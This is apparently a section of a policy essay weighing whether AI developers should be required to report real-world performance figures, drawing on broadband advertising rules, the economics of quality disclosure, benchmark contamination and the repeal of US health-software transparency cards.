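Regulators of broadband advertising have mostly relied on the speeds customers can get rather than on laboratory tests. Before May 2018, British internet providers could advertise an "up to" speed if at least 10 percent of their customers could get it. Since then, an advertised speed has had to be available to at least half of customers at peak time, between 8 and 10 pm, and providers have had to call it an average. Advertised speeds for basic copper lines fell from "up to 17" megabits a second to an average of 10 or 11, though the lines hadn't changed.

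The American broadband label, which the Federal Communications Commission introduced in 2024, shows each plan's typical download and upload speeds and typical delay. Providers can take these figures from the commission's measurement programme or from other sources, such as their own tests. Allowing this choice saves small companies money but makes labels harder to compare than if every provider used the same method.

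These rules avoid most of the steps above. Nobody has to invent a representative load or guess the default settings, because the test measures customers' ordinary evening use. That also makes the test hard for a provider to detect.

The approach has two weaknesses. A provider's typical speed depends on who its customers are, so one with many rural customers on long copper lines looks worse than a city rival with identical equipment. AI systems whose users submit long, difficult documents would look slow for the same reason, unless developers reported short and long inputs separately. A median also hides the worst cases. If half of all answers start within two seconds and a tenth take more than 30, "two seconds" is true but rather misleading, so an AI version of the rule should also report times for the slowest tenth.

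Developers could quickly adopt something like the British rule for speed, cost and failed requests, since they already log these for every customer. They could publish the figures for each setting and input length at the busiest hours, and the retester could check them through its ordinary accounts. Accuracy is harder to measure than broadband speed. A customer's router can measure the speed of its connection, but an AI system's log doesn't record whether the contract summary left out a clause.

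## Should developers be required to report effective performance?

Developers could adopt a standard test without a law, and economists have a well-known argument that the good ones would. Akerlof's used-car market fails because owners can't prove that their cars are good. If sellers can prove quality cheaply, almost the opposite happens. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

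### Why good sellers might disclose anyway

Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a system to be worth. If no developer discloses quality, buyers expect 50, so every developer with a system above 50 gains by publishing its result. The undisclosed systems now average 25, so developers with systems above 25 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until every developer except the worst has published. Buyers can then treat a developer's silence as proof of poor quality, so a law requiring disclosure would add costs without telling them anything new.

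The process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points of quality. Developers with systems below 20 will then stay silent, because publishing a result of 20 leaves a net 10, which is also the average quality of the undisclosed systems.

Dranove and Jin list eight conditions behind the basic result. The AI market meets few of them:

| Condition | Does the AI market meet it? |
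|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | No, accuracy, speed and cost can rank products differently |
| Sellers know their own quality | Partly, they know their test scores better than their customers' error rates |
| Disclosure is free | Nearly, for large developers |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards each other | Doubtful, since a few large developers watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Mostly |
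| Buyers all want the same thing | No, a law firm and a help desk have different work |
| Buyers interpret silence correctly | Often not |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | No, since few sellers publish effective performance |

When some developers haven't measured their own systems, others can hide poor results by staying silent. Suppose a quarter of developers have never measured their systems, which average 50. Developers who know their systems score below 33 make up another quarter of the market and average about 17. If both groups stay silent, their systems average 33 overall. A developer with a score of 30 therefore does better by saying nothing, because buyers can't tell its system from an untested one. Workado, which sold a detector built on someone else's model, may not have known how well the detector performed.

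Buyers also have to notice when information is missing. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have rarely posted their hygiene reports until a law required it. Similarly, 21 of the 39 fact sheets that vendors gave the GovAI Coalition contained no performance results. Vendors would have been unlikely to omit them if agencies treated the omission as proof of a bad product.

A seller with a good product may not want to disclose its quality, even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, sellers of both good and bad products may prefer not to disclose. Better information can make customers more willing to switch, which forces prices down.

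The argument also assumes that buyers can verify what a seller publishes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which included a score of 73.1 percent on an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI didn't disclose what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

AI developers publish a great deal, but mainly what helps them sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that capability scores make good marketing. Only 4 of the 13 companies it assessed tested for risks before release and reported the results when they released the model. Amazon, Meta, xAI and others didn't disclose how they number versions, so a customer may not know when a model has changed.

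The failure of unraveling doesn't by itself justify a law requiring disclosure. Dranove and Jin explain that if sellers stay silent only because of the cost of disclosing, requiring disclosure costs society more than it is worth. But for a large AI developer, cost is probably the least important reason. The case for a requirement is stronger where sellers don't know their products' effective performance or buyers don't notice that this information is missing.

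### The case for a duty

A developer can't create a common measure of effective performance alone. One that reports an honest score looks worse than rivals that report flattering ones, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others. A law could make them all start reporting effective performance at the same time.

Buyers rely on existing benchmark scores even though the scores have faults. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers showing that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Yet *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores on some benchmarks than the developers reported.

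Several researchers want at least some compulsory disclosure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that developers should disclose when a model's earlier exposure to test questions has materially raised its score. Accuracy on one benchmark's law questions fell by 19.8 points when the questions were worded less directly, though some of that drop may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than memorisation. The checks needed only public tools and modest fees. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes requiring developers of models built with substantial public computing support to report scores on a specified set of benchmarks, along with the version, prompts and tools used.

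Some experimental evidence suggests that a second, more realistic figure would help. In Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, a third of the bad systems had a high accuracy score, much like a flattering headline figure. When three out of ten systems were bad, participants who saw this score made about 1.2 more correct decisions in ten. When nine out of ten were bad, the score alone made no clear difference, but adding a data-quality score, which showed how well a system would generalise, led to about three more correct decisions in ten than giving no information. The researchers suggest that simple, enforceable rules may work better than detailed reporting.

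Small deployers would benefit most, since few can run a 200-task test of their own or negotiate for a vendor's results.

The people whom a system affects often have no say in choosing it. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI in Texas approved 62 percent of requests, and that clinician review raised the total to 84 percent. The clinicians therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the AI hadn't. Such a system might be meant to pass doubtful cases to a person, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But the patients couldn't choose a better system, and Medicare pays the vendors partly out of the savings from denials. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors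 without telling the public. The figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

### The repeal of the US health-software duty

The federal rule that made developers of certified health software supply 31 facts about each predictive tool will end on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the repeal in October. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, says these facts were meant to let users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

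ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover algorithm safety. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the repeal. ONC also predicts in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers to certification will increase competition. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, broadly welcomed the rule, though its statement didn't mention the cards.

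A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That seems a good answer to ONC's first argument, since the cards can help those staff even if the people who use the software don't read them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label, which people also read before they buy.

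The cost of the duty is hard to estimate. The government expects to save $1.55 billion, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) shows that this figure covers the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification requirements unrelated to the cards. The duty lasted less than two years and let each developer choose its own test, so it offers little evidence of how useful a standard figure would be.

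### The case against a duty

Artificial Analysis, Gray Swan and MLCommons already compare AI products, though no law requires them to. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out that a leaderboard can also publish each entrant's test conditions beside its score without any agreement among vendors. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends voluntary outside audits, and checks by the platforms that host models. For the best-known language models, this is a good objection to a reporting requirement, because buyers can already look up their speed and cost.

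The case for relying on independent testing is much weaker for specialised products. A testing firm has little reason to examine a tool that reads permit applications for forty towns. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) also notes that outside evaluators sometimes need the developer's cooperation.

Testers also need income, and those that charge developers have a reason to please them. Charging readers instead shuts out buyers who can't pay, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out. Even when testers are unbiased, buyers can get a biased picture if developers advertise only their best result.

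Opponents can also argue that any official test would soon be out of date, and recent history supports them. Scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Ganhotra reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found about 30 percent of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A regulator that had written either benchmark into law would have been enforcing a faulty test, and replacing it could have been slow, since revising an EU appliance label takes four to five years.

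The best reply is that a law can set the duty to report and leave the test questions to a technical body that replaces them every year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly proposes requiring testers to disclose how they design and check a benchmark, but not necessarily the live questions. This approach should work for reading invoices, where people agree on the right answers, but it isn't convincing for long, open-ended agent tasks. OpenAI endorsed two faulty tests in a row despite having plenty of money and engineers.

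Requiring developers to report a figure also encourages them to optimize for it. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that hospital report cards led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores but harmed those patients. They also describe a model in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality neglect the others. An AI developer might likewise improve its tool's accuracy on standard invoices but neglect the clarity of its explanations.

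Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that developers already chase scores, and that the duty would give them a more useful one. *Benchmarking is Broken* mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single benchmark. Keeping test questions secret can help, but not always. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Hiding the questions and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, because the result depends on the market they designed. Nobody seems to have a convincing solution for the qualities a test doesn't measure.

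Compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. Suppose a company with $500,000 in annual revenue updates its product four times a year and runs the full test each time. At $14,000 a run, the computing alone would take 11 percent of its revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.01 percent on the same tests.

Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also exempt many of the specialised products that nobody else tests. A smaller test would be better. Running 200 tasks once would cost about $700 at the same rate and would still catch most overstatements of ten points. Marking would cost extra, and small vendors might reasonably ask for public money to cover it.

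Developers can fairly object that their customers' choices affect the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompts, settings and surrounding software as part of what a test measures. Epic, for example, can't control which alarm threshold a hospital picks. Developers could still declare a value for stated conditions only, as with cars, which is enough to compare products fairly. But the objection holds when a deployer has rebuilt most of the system around a general-purpose model, because the model's score then predicts very little about the finished product. Any duty to report should then fall on whoever sells that product.

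The existence of deception law seems the weakest reason to reject a reporting duty, since that law doesn't require a seller who makes no claims to disclose anything, or two honest sellers to use the same test. It also works poorly when a score is correct but the conclusion drawn from it isn't. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark whose results companies often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

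### Four designs compared

A duty could apply when a developer advertises a figure, when the use is high-risk, when a public body buys the product, or to every AI product on sale. These designs differ in who pays, how many deployers they help and how easily a seller can get around them:

| Duty applies to | Cost | Coverage | Exposure to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised figures | Low, and sellers can avoid it | Only products with numerical claims | High, since sellers can switch to vague claims |
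| High-risk uses | Moderate to high per product | Decisions that can seriously harm people, but little office work | Moderate, since sellers can argue that a product falls outside the category |
| Public purchases | Moderate, shared between seller and buyer | Products that governments buy | Lower, if the buyer tests the system it receives |
| Every AI product | High | Nearly all deployers | High, since the figure affects every sale |

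A duty on advertised figures would work like the FTC's guide on mileage claims. A developer that quoted its best score would also have to show the standard one prominently. Where no standard test exists, the duty could require the developer to publish what Ganhotra calls an audit trail, which includes how people checked the benchmark, what they did about leaked questions and the score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. This would cost little and would deal directly with misleading numbers. But some developers would respond by advertising no numbers, and they would lose few sales if buyers didn't count the omission against them.

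A duty limited to high-risk uses would still protect many of the people who can't choose which system is used on them, such as patients and job applicants. Many high-risk products also do one specific job, which makes them easier to test than a general chatbot. The EU's accuracy rules are already limited to high-risk uses, but they lack a common test.

A rule that AI developers must report known weaknesses could discourage them from looking for more. Drug companies could face a similar incentive. Dranove and Jin point out that a company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found. Requiring AI developers to run a specified test and report the result, whatever they already know, avoids this problem.

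Public bodies could introduce a reporting requirement soonest by making it a condition of purchase. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on procurement and performance measurement already gives agencies the authority to demand rigorous, continuing evaluation. Such a condition can also reach well beyond government. Certification of health software is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare programmes, and National Law Review reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors use certified products. The repeal shows that an agency can also withdraw such a condition quickly.

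Vendors could still sell governments a better configuration than other customers get, so a published test result should name the settings and version tested. A town that tests a system has to publish the result, or nobody else will benefit from the test.

Of the four options, only a general duty to report effective performance would reliably help a law firm choose a chatbot. But it would need a separate test for each common use, and for most uses nobody has built one. The duty could start with response times, costs and failed requests, which developers already log. Governments should be wary of tying taxes or penalties to the reported figures. European car makers gamed their figures much more after governments did this, though some buyers may have gained from the gaming.

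The narrower designs could also make the broader ones easier to introduce. If public buyers paid for a good test of invoice readers and published the results, the FTC would have an official figure to compare with advertisements. It had no such figure when it challenged Workado.
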